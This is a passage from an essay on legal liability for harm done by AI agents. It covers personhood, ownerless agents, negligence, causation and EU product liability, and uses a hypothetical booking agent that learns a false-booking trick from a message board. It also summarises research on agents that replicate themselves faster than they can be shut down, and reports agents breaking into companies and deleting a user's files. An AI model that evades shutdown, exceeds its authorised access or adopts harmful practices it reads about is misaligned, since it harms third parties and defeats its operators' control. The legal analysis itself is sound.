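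The most serious worry is that firms would use electronic persons to avoid liability. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports this concern among American lawmakers and legal experts. Defenders can reply that companies already shield their shareholders from liability, and that most people accept this. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) accepts that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI systems, but argues that any limit on liability must be transparent and follow the rules that bind other companies. Even then, a bank that lends to a company can check its finances and ask for security, while the family could do neither because they never agreed to deal with the agent and did not know it existed.

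The proposal has made little progress. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites the legal scholar Baeyaert, who says that the European Union and other jurisdictions are reluctant to give AI formal legal status and that the EU has dropped the idea of electronic personhood. Baeyaert prefers limited recognition in particular fields, with people remaining ultimately liable.

Some American states have gone further and prohibited legal personhood for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (September 2026) adds Tennessee and counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* explains that the motives include religious belief, child safety and keeping people accountable for harm. All three articles argue that the laws are premature.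 Much of their criticism concerns the claim that AI cannot be conscious, but a legislature can make a travel firm pay for harm its agent causes without settling that question.

### Agents that outlast their owners

The case for making an agent liable is stronger when there is no owner to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an agent that has no identifiable owner but keeps running and causes harm. Searching for a responsible person may then be futile, so the paper argues for ways to hold the agent itself, or some entity connected with it, accountable.

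*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent might reach that position. It would first have to earn at least as much as it spends on computing, tools and transaction fees, including the cost of failed attempts. It would also need to rent new servers and start copies of itself faster than others could shut them down. A fully independent agent could also adapt its methods, for example when a platform blocked it. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found no system that met all these conditions. They reported one agent that had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars in a week. They also cited a test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance-style projects, although agents have improved considerably since then.

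A more ordinary version of this could happen with the booking agent. Suppose the travel firm closes in June but has already paid for the agent's servers until September. The agent keeps taking bookings and collecting commission in a digital wallet, which holds 15,000 euros by September. The family has nobody to sue in the usual way, and that money may be all it can recover.

Qu and colleagues propose letting courts freeze or seize an agent's funds, while still holding liable the people who materially helped to deploy it or profited from it. This seems better than full personhood, because the family could take the money in the agent's wallet and still pursue the firm's former owners. The agent may not even need to be a legal person, since courts in maritime cases have long let claimants seize a ship and take payment from its sale.

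*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers an imagined "Orphan AI" that has broken away from its maker, called Parent. The paper argues that the law could hold Parent strictly liable even if Parent programmed the AI responsibly and could not have foreseen the break. That works if someone can identify Parent and Parent still has money to pay.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) proposes rules to prevent this situation. Every agent would have to be registered with a named owner, and an agent set up to act only for itself could not be registered. An agent that lost touch with its owner would lose its credentials after a time, and participating services would then refuse it. In the June example, a hotel that checked credentials would stop accepting the agent's bookings once its credentials expired, but the family would still have no compensation for the nights already lost. Some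 services would probably not check credentials, especially those that accept digital currency from anonymous customers. The paper leaves open whether the law should ever recognise an ownerless agent as a person.

### Blame and compensation

Danaher cites a list from a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that separates several problems often grouped together as a "gap". There may be nobody to blame for a harm, nobody to explain it publicly, or nobody to pay for it. There may also be nobody with a duty to prevent future harm, and nobody trying to become the kind of person who takes responsibility.

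Matthias's argument is strongest when applied to blame. If the travel firm's employees neither knew of the trick nor had reason to look for it, it would be unjust to blame them as if they had invented the guests themselves. But a machine's ability to learn does not show that they were careful. Somebody may have ignored a run of last-minute cancellations or connected the board without thinking about what was on it. Those would be ordinary failures, and that person could deserve blame for them even without foreseeing the false names.

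Compensation needs a different justification. The firm earned money on each stay, chose what the agent could read and was free to disconnect it. It can also spread the cost. If it made 20,000 bookings that season, the family's loss comes to two euros a booking, whereas a business with 24 rooms might close if it had to bear the whole loss. None of these reasons depends on anyone at the firm having behaved badly. Matthias calls it an injustice to hold people responsible for actions they could not sufficiently control. That is a good objection to punishing the firm's staff, but a weak objection to making the firm pay compensation, because it could have insured against that expense.

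Even liability without blame has to be fair to the party that pays. Asaro argues that those who will be liable should be able to understand the risk they take on and have some way to manage it. He also warns that a large and uncertain liability could keep useful systems off the market. The travel firm could manage its risk by reading the notes or closing off the board. The model's developer could see neither the notes nor the board, so there is less reason to hold it liable.

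## Negligence: foreseeable harm, reasonable care and proof of cause

The family in the hotel example would probably consider negligence first, which Ramakrishnan describes as the common law's most general and flexible claim. The family would have to prove that the party it sued owed it a duty of care, that the party took less than reasonable care, that this carelessness caused a loss, and that the law compensates losses of that type. It would not have to show that anyone wanted its rooms to stay empty. The biggest obstacle to its claim may be unrelated to AI.

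### Duty and purely financial loss

Herbosch (2025) writes in *Liability for AI Agents* that software developers have two main duties in American law: to make their software reliable and to tell users how to rely on it safely. Deployers do not owe a special duty just because they use AI. Their duty depends on their relationship to the injured person. For example, a doctor who uses an agent owes a patient the care of a reasonably competent doctor. Everyone must also take reasonable care not to injure others physically, but American law recognises no equivalent general duty to avoid causing financial loss.

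The family's 40,000 euros is that kind of loss. English and German law also restrict such claims, while French law has no special rule against them. The usual reason for the restriction is that financial losses can spread almost without limit. A careless driver who blocks a bridge may cost thousands of businesses a morning's trade, and he could never compensate them all.

This reason is fairly weak in the hotel example, because the agent dealt directly with each hotel it harmed. Courts also make exceptions, for example when someone carelessly gives false information to a person who is likely to rely on it. Herbosch cites a 2024 Canadian decision that applied this exception to an airline's chatbot. The family could argue that each booking was a false statement that a guest was coming, and that the family relied on it when turning other people away. A court might answer that such claims require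 a closer relationship than a hotel has with an unknown customer.

Rachum-Twaig gives the restriction as one reason why tort law is poorly suited to learning machines. But the restriction would protect a careless human travel agent just as well. From here on, suppose that the family sues in a country whose courts accept its claim.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Foreseeability can matter to duty, to breach and to the legal limits on cause. In *Figuring Foreseeability*, Owen (2009) calls it "the dark matter of tort" because it holds negligence law together and is hard to define precisely.

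Courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, Post Office workers left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have expected burned him badly. The Post Office was still liable, because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp.

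In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, Rachum-Twaig (2020) argues that this test largely fails to cover learned behaviour. The designer gives a learning machine a goal, and the machine works out how to reach it. Its behaviour becomes harder to predict as the goal gets vaguer and as the machine interacts with more people and other machines. If nobody can foresee the harm, a court has trouble deciding which precautions were reasonable and whether their absence caused the harm. The technology also changes so fast that a standard of care has little time to settle.

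Herbosch takes nearly the opposite view. An agent can be expected to make mistakes, even if the way it makes them is surprising, and its task usually shows what harm they could cause. A self-driving car may hit someone, and a diagnostic tool may miss a tumour. Herbosch thinks many writers exaggerate how unpredictable current systems are, because they credit these systems with abilities that only a much more general intelligence would have.

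His argument depends on agents having narrow tasks, and he concedes that it may weaken as they become more autonomous. It has already begun to weaken, since the same model may now both write software and book travel. But an agent's tools still limit the harm it can do. The booking agent can only search for, book and cancel rooms, so anyone listing the ways it might hurt a hotel would soon think of false or excessive bookings.

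Much of the dispute is therefore about how to describe the harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to emphasise the exact chain of events. In the hotel example, the parties could choose among at least three descriptions:

- The agent may cause somebody a loss.
- The agent may pick up a practice that breaks hotels' booking rules and costs them income.
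- The agent may hold rooms under invented names and cancel them shortly before six.

Describing the harm as a loss to somebody would make everything foreseeable, since almost any business may cause one. Nobody could have predicted the cancellations shortly before six, so that description would make the harm unforeseeable. The risk of broken booking rules seems the best description, because it is specific enough for the travel firm to know what to look for. But no fixed rule requires a court to choose it, and Abungu warns that two judges could reach very different conclusions about the same accident.

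Abungu proposes that, in American states where foreseeability helps decide whether a duty exists, courts should accept as a general matter that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing something other than what people intended). Courts would still examine the details when deciding breach and cause. Abungu argues that developers choose opaque designs to improve performance, so they should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability.

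This is persuasive when a more predictable design was available. But nobody yet knows how to build a fully intelligible language model that performs as well as opaque ones. Abungu also limits the proposal to personal injury, so it would not help a hotel that had lost only money.

English lawyers have reached a conclusion close to Herbosch's. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, its final statement on harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the draft had defined AI partly by the unpredictable relationship between its input and its output. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the panel nevertheless expects English law to be flexible enough to deal with new problems. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability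 for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that the panel thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. The travel firm could not use this view to pass the whole claim to the model's developer, because it had built the booking agent itself.

### What earlier incidents made foreseeable

A court judges foresight by what a reasonable defendant would have known when it acted, so the date of the act matters. Tay's posts in 2016 showed early on that software can pick up bad behaviour from strangers, but the harm was offensive speech, as it was with Grok in 2025. A travel firm that connected its agent to a booking board in the spring of 2025 could fairly argue that offensive posts by chatbots had given it little warning of false bookings.

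That defence became much weaker in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had shared methods on a message board and broken into another company. On 3 August, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had also broken into other companies. In October, *They can book trips and manage work projects* (Chesterman, 2026) discussed OpenAI's disclosure in a Singapore newspaper for general readers. A firm that set up its booking agent in the spring of 2027 would find it hard to claim that nobody could have known agents might learn from one another how to get round rules.

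Developers know more about their models than a travel firm does, so they should recognize such a risk sooner. Given what its staff had seen since late May, OpenAI could hardly have called a break-in unforeseeable in July 2026.

A harm can be foreseeable even if it is unlikely, and its likelihood mainly affects how much care the travel firm had to take. To argue that the harm was unlikely, the firm's lawyers could cite the research on Moltbook, where agents barely changed what they wrote about after reading one another's posts.

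### What reasonable care costs

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. The case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, concerned a barge that had broken loose while nobody was aboard. On Hand's test, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L.

B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

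Suppose monitoring the agent's bookings for a season would cost the travel firm 3,000 euros. Without monitoring, there is a 10% risk that the agent will cause the family's 40,000-euro loss. The expected loss is 0.10 × 40,000 = 4,000 euros, which is more than the cost of monitoring, so it is careless not to monitor.

This calculation assumes that monitoring would prevent the whole loss. If monitoring had only a 50% chance of catching the trick, it would save 2,000 euros on average, and the firm could reasonably go without it. The calculation also counts only one hotel. If the agent exposed ten similar hotels to the same risk, the expected loss would be 40,000 euros, and even the less effective monitoring would save 20,000 on average. A court should count all ten, because the same monitoring protects them all.

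In reality, nobody knows the probability. With one hotel, monitoring is worth its cost if the risk is above 3,000 ÷ 40,000, or 7.5%. An expert's estimate of 5% would clear the firm, while an estimate of 15% would make it liable, and no study shows which is right. The Tencent tests, in which agents took over another agent's harmful work, measured something too different to provide this probability.

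The uncertainty matters less when a precaution is cheap. The costs below are invented, and each calculation again assumes one hotel and a precaution that would prevent the whole loss.

| Precaution | Cost for the season | Careless to omit if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent read only selected topics on the board | 400 euros | 1% |
| Read the agent's new notes every week | 1,200 euros | 3% |
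| Monitor bookings and cancellations after release | 3,000 euros | 7.5% |

A court that could not decide whether the risk was 5% or 15% could still find the firm careless for not reading the notes. Taking one precaution can also make another unnecessary. If the risk is 10% and reading the notes would prevent 80% of the expected loss, only 800 euros of that loss remains, and reasonable care no longer requires spending another 3,000 euros on monitoring.

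Judges seldom make such calculations and rely more on industry standards, official guidance and research. In *Position*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues suggest using technical research on an AI system's autonomy, complexity and adaptability to identify which harms its developer should foresee and which precautions the developer could reasonably take. Adaptability is the most relevant of these to an agent that learns socially, and research on how agents use their memory could show whether reading the notes once a week is enough.

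For deployers, Herbosch asks whether the agent suited the task and how closely the deployer supervised it. A firm might check every result, only the unusual ones, or the general pattern. He would not demand constant attention, because people are bad at watching a routine process for hours. The travel firm would not have needed to read every confirmation, since a weekly count of cancellations per hotel might have revealed the pattern.

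Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, compare this with a firm's duty to choose and supervise its staff carefully. They expect an agent that books a holiday to need less supervision than one that designs a public library and orders the materials. That is sensible for a single booking, but less so for the travel firm's 20,000 bookings in a season.

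The easiest precaution for the model's developer is a warning. Herbosch thinks developers should tell deployers that agents make mistakes and advise them not to rely on agents uncritically. One clear sentence warning that agents can adopt practices they read about might have been enough to make the travel firm look at the board. A long list of warnings might have been less effective, because people stop paying attention when there are too many.

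Rachum-Twaig would write some of the precautions into law, including monitoring, an emergency brake, and continued support and repairs after release. A court would presume that a firm had been negligent if it omitted them; otherwise, the injured person would have to prove negligence in the usual way. This rule would help the family because the travel firm had not monitored its agent. But an emergency brake and software repairs would not reveal a bad note in the agent's memory, so a list of precautions for agents that learn socially should include checks on what they read and save.

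Sometimes the agent will learn the trick even though the firm has taken every precaution worth its cost. The firm is then not negligent, and the family bears the loss. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Even Herbosch, who wants only limited changes to existing law, would prefer developers to be strictly liable in many cases.

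### Proving that carelessness made a difference

The family must also prove that it would probably have avoided the loss if the firm had been careful. Courts call this the "but for" test. Herbosch explains that the test can be difficult to meet with AI because even a well-made and well-supervised agent makes some mistakes, as would a human clerk in its place.

What the family has to prove depends on which carelessness it alleges. Suppose it says that the firm should have kept the agent off the board. It must then show that the agent would probably not have found the trick by itself. Experts could run the agent 100 times with the tip and 100 times without it. If it uses the trick in 90 runs with the tip and 30 without, the tip accounts for about 60 of the 90, assuming that it never puts the agent off the trick. The probability that the tip made the difference is then

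(90 − 30) ÷ 90 ≈ 67%.

That is more than half, so the family succeeds on this point. But if the agent uses the trick in 50 runs without the tip, the result is (90 − 50) ÷ 90, or about 44%, and the family fails.

The family would do better to argue that the firm should have read the agent's notes. A clerk who opened the file would have found the trick whether the agent had copied it or invented it, so nobody would need to trace where it came from. Huberman warns that harm from a learning machine may be impossible to trace to a careless act by its designers, manufacturers or users. That is a serious problem for a claim about how someone trained a model, but less so for a claim that nobody checked what the agent was doing.

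The family can recover only the losses that came after a careful firm would have discovered the trick. If that was in mid-July, with 200 of the 320 lost room-nights still to come, the firm's carelessness caused 25,000 euros of the 40,000-euro loss.

Some legal doctrines help claimants who cannot show that their version of events is more likely true than not. Under "loss of chance", a court awards damages in proportion to the probability that reasonable care would have prevented the loss. At 44%, the family would get about 17,800 euros. American courts mostly reserve this doctrine for medical cases, where doctors often cannot say whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Herbosch sees the same difficulty in AI cases and would consider extending the doctrine to them.

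Courts may also infer carelessness from the harm itself, as they do when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. Gabison and Xian think judges might do this if a group of agents is too complex or opaque to examine, which in practice would come close to strict liability. But the inference normally relies on experience showing that such harm rarely happens without carelessness, and courts have almost no such experience with agents that learn from one another.

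### Agents with several owners

OpenAI ran all the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so it could not have shifted responsibility to another company's agent. Hugging Face would not need to prove which of about 700 agents copied a particular file. In the hotel example, however, different companies own the agent that posted the tip and the agent that acted on it.

Srinivasan (2026) examines a related arrangement in which one company's agent divides a task and passes parts of it to other companies' agents. Perhaps no person chose that combination of agents, and the first agent's deployer may not know which others took part. If the way the agents worked together causes harm, the claimant must show what each contributed. This is close to impossible without a record of what passed between them, and without that record the court also has no evidence for dividing the fault. A Californian law, in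 force since January 2026, prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but Srinivasan points out that it has no rule for how several developers should share liability.

Srinivasan proposes three remedies:

- Agents would have to log every hand-off, including the instructions they received and the results they produced.
- Each agent would carry a verifiable identity that links it to its developer.
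- Legislators would decide how several developers share liability, for example by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

These remedies fit delegation better than social learning. The booking agent received no task from the agent that posted the tip, so a log of hand-offs would not mention the tip. To help the family, the log would also have to record what the booking agent read before it changed its behaviour. The identity standard would be more useful, because it could connect both the tip and the false bookings to a company.

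Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, offers a simpler answer from promise theory, which models systems whose parts make their own decisions. Whoever receives an offer, instruction or piece of information can refuse it, so the receiver is responsible. The booking agent was free to ignore the tip, and Burgess gives ultimate responsibility for an agent to its owner. On this view the travel firm should answer for the bookings, which seems right. But the law does not always excuse the person who supplied the bad idea. Herbosch mentions "enabling torts", which make a person liable for carelessly enabling someone else's carelessness. Some scholars criticise that doctrine, but under it a firm that carelessly let its agent advertise ways to deceive hotels might share the liability.

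Repetition makes the source of a practice harder to prove. Suppose the booking agent read the same tip from agents at two firms, and either tip would have been enough to teach it the trick. The agent would have learned the trick without either one of the tips, so neither firm's tip passes the "but for" test. When two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, American courts have often held each person who carelessly started a fire liable. English law has a related principle, material contribution, under which a defendant can be liable if their carelessness added more than trivially to the damage. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* notes that the UK Taskforce added a discussion of this principle to its final statement.

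Alternative causation is a different problem, in which several parties were careless but only one caused the harm, and nobody can tell which. The best-known example is *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. The court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. The German Civil Code contains a similar rule.

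The family could use such a rule if two firms had failed to supervise their agents and the hotel could not tell which agent had made a given booking. It would be harder to use against 40 firms, some of which might have supervised their agents well. In a 1980 case about a harmful drug, California's highest court let injured women recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. By analogy, a careless firm whose agent had made 5% of the late cancellations in the area would pay 2,000 euros of the family's loss. This resembles Teubner's risk pool. However, few courts have extended the market-share rule to other products, and the family would need data from the booking platforms to calculate each firm's share.

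### Dividing the loss among five parties

For deciding a party's liability, *Acting with AI* (2026) emphasises several facts that tort law already uses: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and departure from the assigned task. In the hotel example, control and authorisation point mainly to the travel firm.

A court might divide the family's loss as follows. The percentages are invented and assume the court finds every party except the customer careless.

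| Party | Possible carelessness | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Did not warn that the model may adopt practices it reads about | 10% | 4,000 euros |
| Travel firm | Allowed access to the board and did not check notes or bookings | 60% | 24,000 euros |
| Customer | None, having only asked for a room | 0% | 0 euros |
| Board's operator | Left the tip online after complaints | 10% | 4,000 euros |
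| Firms whose agents posted the tip | Did not check what their agents posted | 20% | 8,000 euros |

The developer would pay nothing if it had given a proper warning, and the operator would pay nothing if it had no reason to know of the tip. In either case, the others' shares would increase. The travel firm might also argue that the hotel was careless about its own interests, perhaps because it asked for no deposit during its busiest season. If the court agreed and set the hotel's share at 10%, the family would recover no more than 36,000 euros.

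How much the family can collect, and from whom, depends on whether liability is joint and several. If it is, the family can collect all 40,000 euros from the travel firm, which must then try to recover 16,000 from the others. If each party owes only its own share, the family has to pursue every one of them, and it loses 8,000 euros if it can't find the firms that posted the tip. Gabison and Xian expect courts to prefer joint and several liability when they cannot separate the causes, because it spares them a long dispute between experts.

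That rule protects the family at the travel firm's expense, which is reasonable because the firm is better placed to find out whose agents wrote the tip. The firm can also allocate part of the risk in advance through its contract with the model's developer. In England, a 1978 Act lets a party that has paid compensation seek a contribution from others responsible for the same damage. Shoosmiths gives the Taskforce's example of a hospital trust that is liable to a patient because of a defect in a diagnostic tool and then claims part of the money from the tool's developer.

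Gabison and Xian warn that if only the coordinating agent's side is liable, those who supply the other agents have little reason to improve them. The same would be true of the firms that posted the tip if the travel firm could never identify them or recover anything from them.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier to prove. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed a breach of the duty of care unless the defendant proved otherwise.

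The other part dealt with cause. The claimant would first have had to prove that the defendant had broken a rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that the AI system's output had caused the damage. If it was reasonably likely that the defendant's fault had influenced the output, the court would then have presumed that it had. The defendant could have rebutted that presumption too. Herbosch thinks such a rule would also have encouraged developers and deployers to keep good logs, since they would have needed them for their defense.

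The proposal would have given the family only modest help. A booking agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the disclosure rule would probably not have applied. The presumption of cause would have applied only if the court considered the connection excessively difficult to prove. To rely on it, the family would first have had to find out whose agent made the bookings and show that the firm was at fault. National law would still have decided which losses deserve compensation, so any restriction on purely financial loss would have remained.

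Ashurst notes that the EU has since scrapped the proposal. The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme that February, saying it foresaw no agreement. Some governments and industry groups had argued that the directive was unnecessary alongside the EU's revised product liability rules, which contain their own presumptions. The Commission was also trying to reduce regulation at the time. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the decision. For claims based on fault, each member state's law still largely determines whether a claimant like the family gets any help with proof.

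## Liability without fault: defective products and dangerous activities

A careful travel firm is not negligent, even if its agent leaves a hotel empty for a summer. Under product liability, the injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. From 9 December 2026, new European rules apply this liability to software, including AI that keeps learning after its release. The rules deal fairly well with learned behaviour, but they provide compensation for only some kinds of damage, which do not include a hotel's lost income.

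### A defect that appears after sale

A court can judge whether a kettle's wiring was safe when the kettle left the factory. Under the European rules of 1985, a manufacturer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale.

When the booking agent started work, its memory contained no note about invented guests. If the note is the defect, it arose later, and the 1985 rule might protect the firm that built the agent. A claimant could answer that the agent was defective from its first day, because it would adopt a stranger's method without asking anyone. The court would then have to decide how much resistance to bad advice people are entitled to expect, since any agent that can learn may learn something harmful.

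It is also harder to say who made the defective thing. One company trained the model, the travel firm gave it memory and tools, strangers supplied the trick, and the agent wrote the note.

### Products and manufacturers under the new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive 2024/2853, replaces the 1985 rules. Software now counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, but information does not. The directive therefore covers the booking agent but not the tip on the board. A skill could be software or information, since code that the agent runs is probably software and a page of written advice is probably information.

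Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for its defects.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, puts their own name on it or develops it for their own use. The travel firm counts as a manufacturer even though it never sold its agent, because it built the agent and used it in its own business. The model is a component of the agent, so the model's developer is also liable if the model is defective and made the agent defective. If a manufacturer is based outside the European Union, the injured person can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

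A firm that only buys and uses a finished agent is normally not a manufacturer. The firm becomes one if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. Connecting a purchased agent to a board where strangers post advice might be enough, if that creates a new danger the maker had not foreseen.

### Learning as part of the defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take all the circumstances into account, including any ability the product has to keep learning after release and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. According to the directive's preamble, manufacturers should be responsible for harm from unexpected behaviour if they designed the product to be capable of it. The preamble guides courts but does not bind them. It largely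 reverses Matthias's argument from unpredictability, because the decision to sell an unpredictable machine becomes a reason to hold its manufacturer liable.

A warning does not make a defective product safe. The model's developer might defend a negligence claim by pointing to a clear warning that agents adopt what they read. Under the directive, that warning would be only one of the circumstances considered in deciding whether the product is defective.

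A manufacturer can still argue that the defect arose after release, but it loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. A product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A manufacturer that runs an agent on its own servers can nearly always supply them, so this defence will rarely help it.

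Liability is less clear when an agent acquires something from outside. Suppose a company sells an agent that can install skills from public libraries, and a customer's agent installs one that deletes files. A manufacturer controls another company's component if it authorises or consents to the connection. But under the preamble, it does not consent merely by making the connection technically possible or failing to forbid it, and the company would say it did no more than that. The customer could argue that the agent was defective when sold because a sensibly designed agent would have checked the skill before running it. If the company knew the skill was bad, the customer could add that the company should have sent an update to block it.

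Learning may turn the agent into a new product in law. If continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the preamble treats the modified system as released when the change occurs. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after release, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

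Under this definition, a manufacturer can deny that a change was substantial if it had foreseen the change in its risk assessment. But that assessment would make it very hard to claim that nobody could have discovered the danger.

If a defect in the agent and the acts of the people who taught it together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount, and can try to recover part of it from others who are liable. Microsoft could not have reduced what it owed by pointing to the malice of Tay's users, although the directive does not cover insulting posts as a kind of damage.

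### Proof and defences

The claimant still bears the burden of proof. But once the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. A court can also order the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. In the hotel example, this could mean a readable list of everything the agent read and saved in the week before its behaviour changed.

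Several presumptions make the claimant's task easier. The defendant can rebut each of them.

| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product does not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
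| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The second presumption applies when a product lacks logs that the law requires. The last presumption was written with AI in mind, and it goes further than the presumption of cause in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive because it does not require the claimant to prove anyone's fault. A claimant can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how an AI system works.

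How much the presumption helps the claimant depends on the country. Suppose experts see a 67% probability that a design flaw led the agent to adopt a harmful practice. The claimant would win without the presumption in a court that asks only what is more likely than not. Many European courts require a much higher probability, so the presumption could decide the case there.

Two of the remaining defences matter most for agents. The first is that a component's maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. The model's developer could argue that its model was safe enough and that the danger came from the travel firm's decision to combine it with a permanent memory and a public board. This argument would probably succeed unless the claimant showed that the model was unusually likely to follow bad advice.

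Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer also escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a company is not excused because its own staff had not read the research. Knowledge that emerges while the company still controls the product probably counts too. After OpenAI's disclosures of July 2026, a company would do better to argue that no available test could have found the particular weakness in its agent than that nobody knew of the danger.

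### The hotel and the photographs

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. They cannot claim for property they use only for work, or for data they use for work, even if they also use the data privately. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

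The directive therefore does not cover the family's loss of 40,000 euros. The agent hurt nobody, broke nothing and deleted no files, and lost income counts only when it follows from a covered kind of damage. If the hotel is a company, it also has no rights under the directive, which gives them only to natural persons. Even if the family proved that the agent was defective, it could recover nothing under these rules and would have to rely on national law, including negligence.

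A customer could have a stronger claim. Suppose the travel firm puts its agent into service in January 2027, and a customer gives it access to her online folder to fetch a scan of her passport. The agent has read on the board that clearing out old files makes uploads faster, so it deletes 6,000 private photographs that she has not backed up.

The guest is a natural person, the pictures are private data, and the travel firm is the agent's manufacturer. Few people would expect a booking agent to delete a customer's photographs because of a stranger's tip, so the guest has a strong argument that the agent was defective. The agent learned this after release, but the firm could not use that as a defence because it still controlled the agent. The board's operator would probably owe nothing, because the board supplies information and the agent can book rooms without it, so it is hardly part of the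 product.

Her compensation might be less than she hopes. If a data recovery company charges 900 euros and restores 4,000 of the pictures, she can claim that fee. The other 2,000 may be irreplaceable, but family photographs have no market price, and each country decides whether to compensate people for their sentimental value. If she had kept a backup that she could restore at no cost, she would have no material loss.

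If she were a wedding photographer who also used the photographs to advertise her work, she could not claim for them under the directive. If the agent had published the photographs without deleting them, she would have to rely on data protection law instead.

The directive would have done little about the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face is a company, the private data and code were for professional use, and the agents mostly ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. A manufacturer escapes liability if it can show that it had neither marketed the product nor put it into service, and it is unclear whether an internal test counts as putting a model into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) links recent incidents, including those during testing, to renewed calls for European legislation on AI liability.

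### National implementation

The 27 member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. A late correction made the new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December. An agent released in November 2026 remains under the 1985 rules, unless something it learns later amounts to a substantial modification.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive into national law. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no publicly visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria held a consultation on its draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung*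 (2026) reports that the government had still not submitted a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

These delays matter to claimants because a directive binds governments. Until a country passes a law to implement it, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the new rules against a private company.

National laws will also differ somewhat, although states generally may not make the rules stricter or more lenient. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. If nobody could have discovered an agent's defect, the same agent could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording for the presumption about excessive difficulties. The directive does not expressly allow this, so courts may have to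 decide whether it is lawful.

### Is software a product in the United States?

American product liability is mostly state law, and judges developed it for physical goods. Software companies have argued that a program is a service or a form of speech, and so cannot be a defective product. The argument has some force. Courts seldom treat a dangerous recipe as a defect in a cookbook, partly because strict liability for ideas would make publishers afraid to print them.

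*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested this argument on a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Character Technologies is the company behind Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company replied that strict product liability could not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good.

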